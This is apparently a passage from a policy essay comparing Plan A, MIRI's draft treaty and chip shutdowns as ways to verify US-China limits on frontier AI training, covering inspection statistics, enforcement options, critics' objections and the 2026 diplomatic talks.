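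### Deciding whether an alarm is a fault or a violation

Once inspections begin, the parties will have to decide how to respond to results that look wrong. Suppose inspectors re-run 3,000 pieces of a data centre's work each month. At the earlier example's fault rate of one in a thousand, an honest site would average three failures a month, but would sometimes have five or six. The parties could agree in advance to open an inquiry if a site has eight or more failures in a month.

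| | Honest site | Site that falsifies 0.3% of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a month | 3 | 12 |
| Chance of eight or more | 1.2% | 91% |
| Chance of eight or more in two separate samples | About 1 in 7,000 | 83% |

Among 100 honest data centres, one would reach eight failures by chance in a typical month. Eight failures should therefore lead to a second sample rather than an accusation. The owner has already handed over commitments to the records, so nobody can correct the records between the two samples. The last row assumes that faults are random. One bad batch of chips could spoil both samples, so if the second sample also fails, someone has to examine the machines.

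Daley would give this work to a technical secretariat that both countries govern. The secretariat would compare the records with the chip register and, if they did not match, ask for a visit under agreed restrictions. The parties would decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. An owner who refused the visit would then be breaking a rule, whatever had caused the original alarm.

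MIRI's draft gives the final decision to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. If the council could act only when both agreed, either could block any finding against itself. The draft also supports each country's own efforts to check the other, so a government could reach its own conclusion and respond alone.

The proposals differ in what that response might be:

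- **MIRI's draft** starts with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project, and a MIRI researcher includes destroying AI infrastructure among the options.
- **Plan A** would eventually equip chips with software that lets either government halt their work at any time.
- **AI Frontiers** suggests that a country that loses access could use export controls or cyberattacks on the other's training runs.

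Halting chips is much faster than sanctions and could stop even a 29-day run, but only on chips that have the software. It would also let one government shut down the other's commercial services during an unrelated dispute. A military strike is a stronger deterrent, but officials would want to be very sure before ordering one, and the cheat could keep training while they gathered more evidence.

### Plan A, MIRI's draft and a shutdown

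The AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises the deal as joint regulation of frontier AI, so that neither country has to worry about the other cutting corners.

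*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, says that the verification tools would take one to two years to develop. The plan assumes about ten years before someone could build up enough untracked compute. Under those assumptions, the tools would be useful for a limited time, and each year of delay in building them would shorten it. The plan does not stop AI progress during those ten years. The summary describes rapid growth in the early 2030s and a pause in the mid-2030s, when models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment.

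Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier and for longer. Besides limiting training, their agreement would restrict research into better algorithms, potentially for decades. The research restrictions address the problem that a fixed training limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. But they are harder to verify than limits on chips, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. MIRI's staff admit that they have not yet precisely defined which research they would restrict.

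The two groups also disagree about whether to publish algorithms, as Plan A favours. A reader of the announcement objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal penalties for spreading such ideas. A Plan A co-author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if the drawbacks could be reduced. Another commenter pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew of such a method, each could use it secretly. Chip monitoring would offer little protection whether the method was published or kept secret.

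| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Switching chips off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What continues | Monitored training, with a later pause | Existing AI services and small training runs | Nothing on the chips concerned |
| Intended delay | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | Until it is safe, potentially decades | Until better tools are ready |
| Verification at the start | Tracking chips while engineers build the other tools | Inspectors with continuous access to chips | Seals, cameras and power meters |
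| Main cost | Dependence on lasting cooperation | Restrictions on research and lost AI capabilities | About $125 billion a year if all chips stop |

A shutdown could begin soonest, but governments could hardly sustain it for long, and they could switch off only some of the chips. If they switched off half, developers would have half as much compute for training, and better algorithms would make up the difference in a year at the low rate above or in less than four months at the high rate. A partial shutdown would work best as a temporary measure until another arrangement is in place. None of the three options removes chips that are already hidden.

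MIRI's draft includes a staged path from today's situation to the full agreement, so states could also adopt these proposals in sequence. A government might begin with declarations like those in Daley's example, then switch off the sites it cannot check, and switch them back on as tools for checking them become available. One of Plan A's authors says that Plan S, a longer halt that the scenario mentions only briefly, might be better than Plan A.

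### Objections and replies

Several critics called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". The rules would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

Alexander compares this with how the United States regulates potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies also register, submit to inspections and prove that their stocks are secure, and pharmacies record sales in a database that doctors can read. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but the rules have not turned the country into a police state. Chip makers would be easier to regulate because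 they are fewer and larger. Alexander expects the rules to make chips a few per cent more expensive and the industry unusually annoying to work in.

Plan A does not restrict phones and laptops, so ordinary people would notice little. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to gather secretly. If production of these devices seemed likely to double, Plan A would consider limits, taxes, or redesigning their chips to make them unsuitable for AI training.

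The comparison with medicine rules is a better response to the complaint about everyday surveillance than to the one about power. No foreign government can stop an American pharmacy from selling Xanax, but under Plan A Beijing could eventually halt chips in an American data centre. China has the same fear about American control, as shown by its dispute with Nvidia over alleged back doors. MIRI's draft also goes well beyond the medicine rules, because it would restrict what scientists can research and have inspectors interview them.

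A licensing system could also entrench the companies that already have licences. Fist and colleagues say any policy on automated AI research should avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few firms. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. Plan A relies on openness, so that outsiders can see how companies and governments use their models.

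Even Alexander concedes that Plan A would limit freedom in one way, by having the United States and China stop companies from training new models with public weights after 2030. He replies that such models may disappear anyway, since a company that spent $10 billion on training would have little reason to give the result away. If he is right, the ban would limit freedom only slightly, but it would also achieve little. It would matter most if someone did want to release a powerful model, because nobody could withdraw the copies afterwards.

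Countries outside the agreement could also benefit, and eventually catch up, while its members held back. Scher and colleagues propose offering other states security and access to AI services if they join, and imposing sanctions if they do not. The threat of sanctions is credible because there are few chip suppliers, so a country outside the agreement would struggle to obtain enough new chips. Sanctions would be less effective against chips it already had.

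The benefits people would give up are harder to estimate. A treatment that AI would have helped discover in 2031 might arrive years later, and MIRI's researchers list the loss of useful capabilities among the costs of their own plan. AI Frontiers would reduce this loss by allowing training for approved purposes such as medicine. Plan A would give up far less. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a slowdown in which economic growth would still about double each year and only 8% of Americans would have a paid job by the middle of the 2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Better verification would not persuade critics who doubt that superintelligence would be catastrophic, because they see no reason to accept any of these costs.

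### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to let the other verify limits on its AI training. China was the first to give talks on AI a formal status. It announced them as an outcome of Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing, while Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

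On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent made a more specific proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan, suggesting an alert system for AI incidents. He kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, both governments endorsed a channel for incidents. The passages of their statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* do not mention verification.

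Even an incident channel needs information that governments may not have. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires such reports. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese regulators have broader powers, but several agencies share them and none specialises in AI safety.

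At the November summit in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent later announced an understanding on military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

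Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200s it could still buy under licence while it tried to build its own supply. As that supply grows, a register would depend more on inspections in Chinese factories, which Washington cannot impose through export rules.

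Outside experts expect little more for now. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support.

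Scholars in both countries have gone further than their governments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favours cryptographic records that show outsiders what a model did without revealing its weights. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is a joint study by American, Chinese and other researchers. It discusses how to check claims about AI through human oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust.

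China already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its civil nuclear sites alongside two Chinese agencies, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this arrangement as a precedent for AI. But those inspectors answer to an international body, while a bilateral agreement might ask China to admit inspectors who report to the US government.
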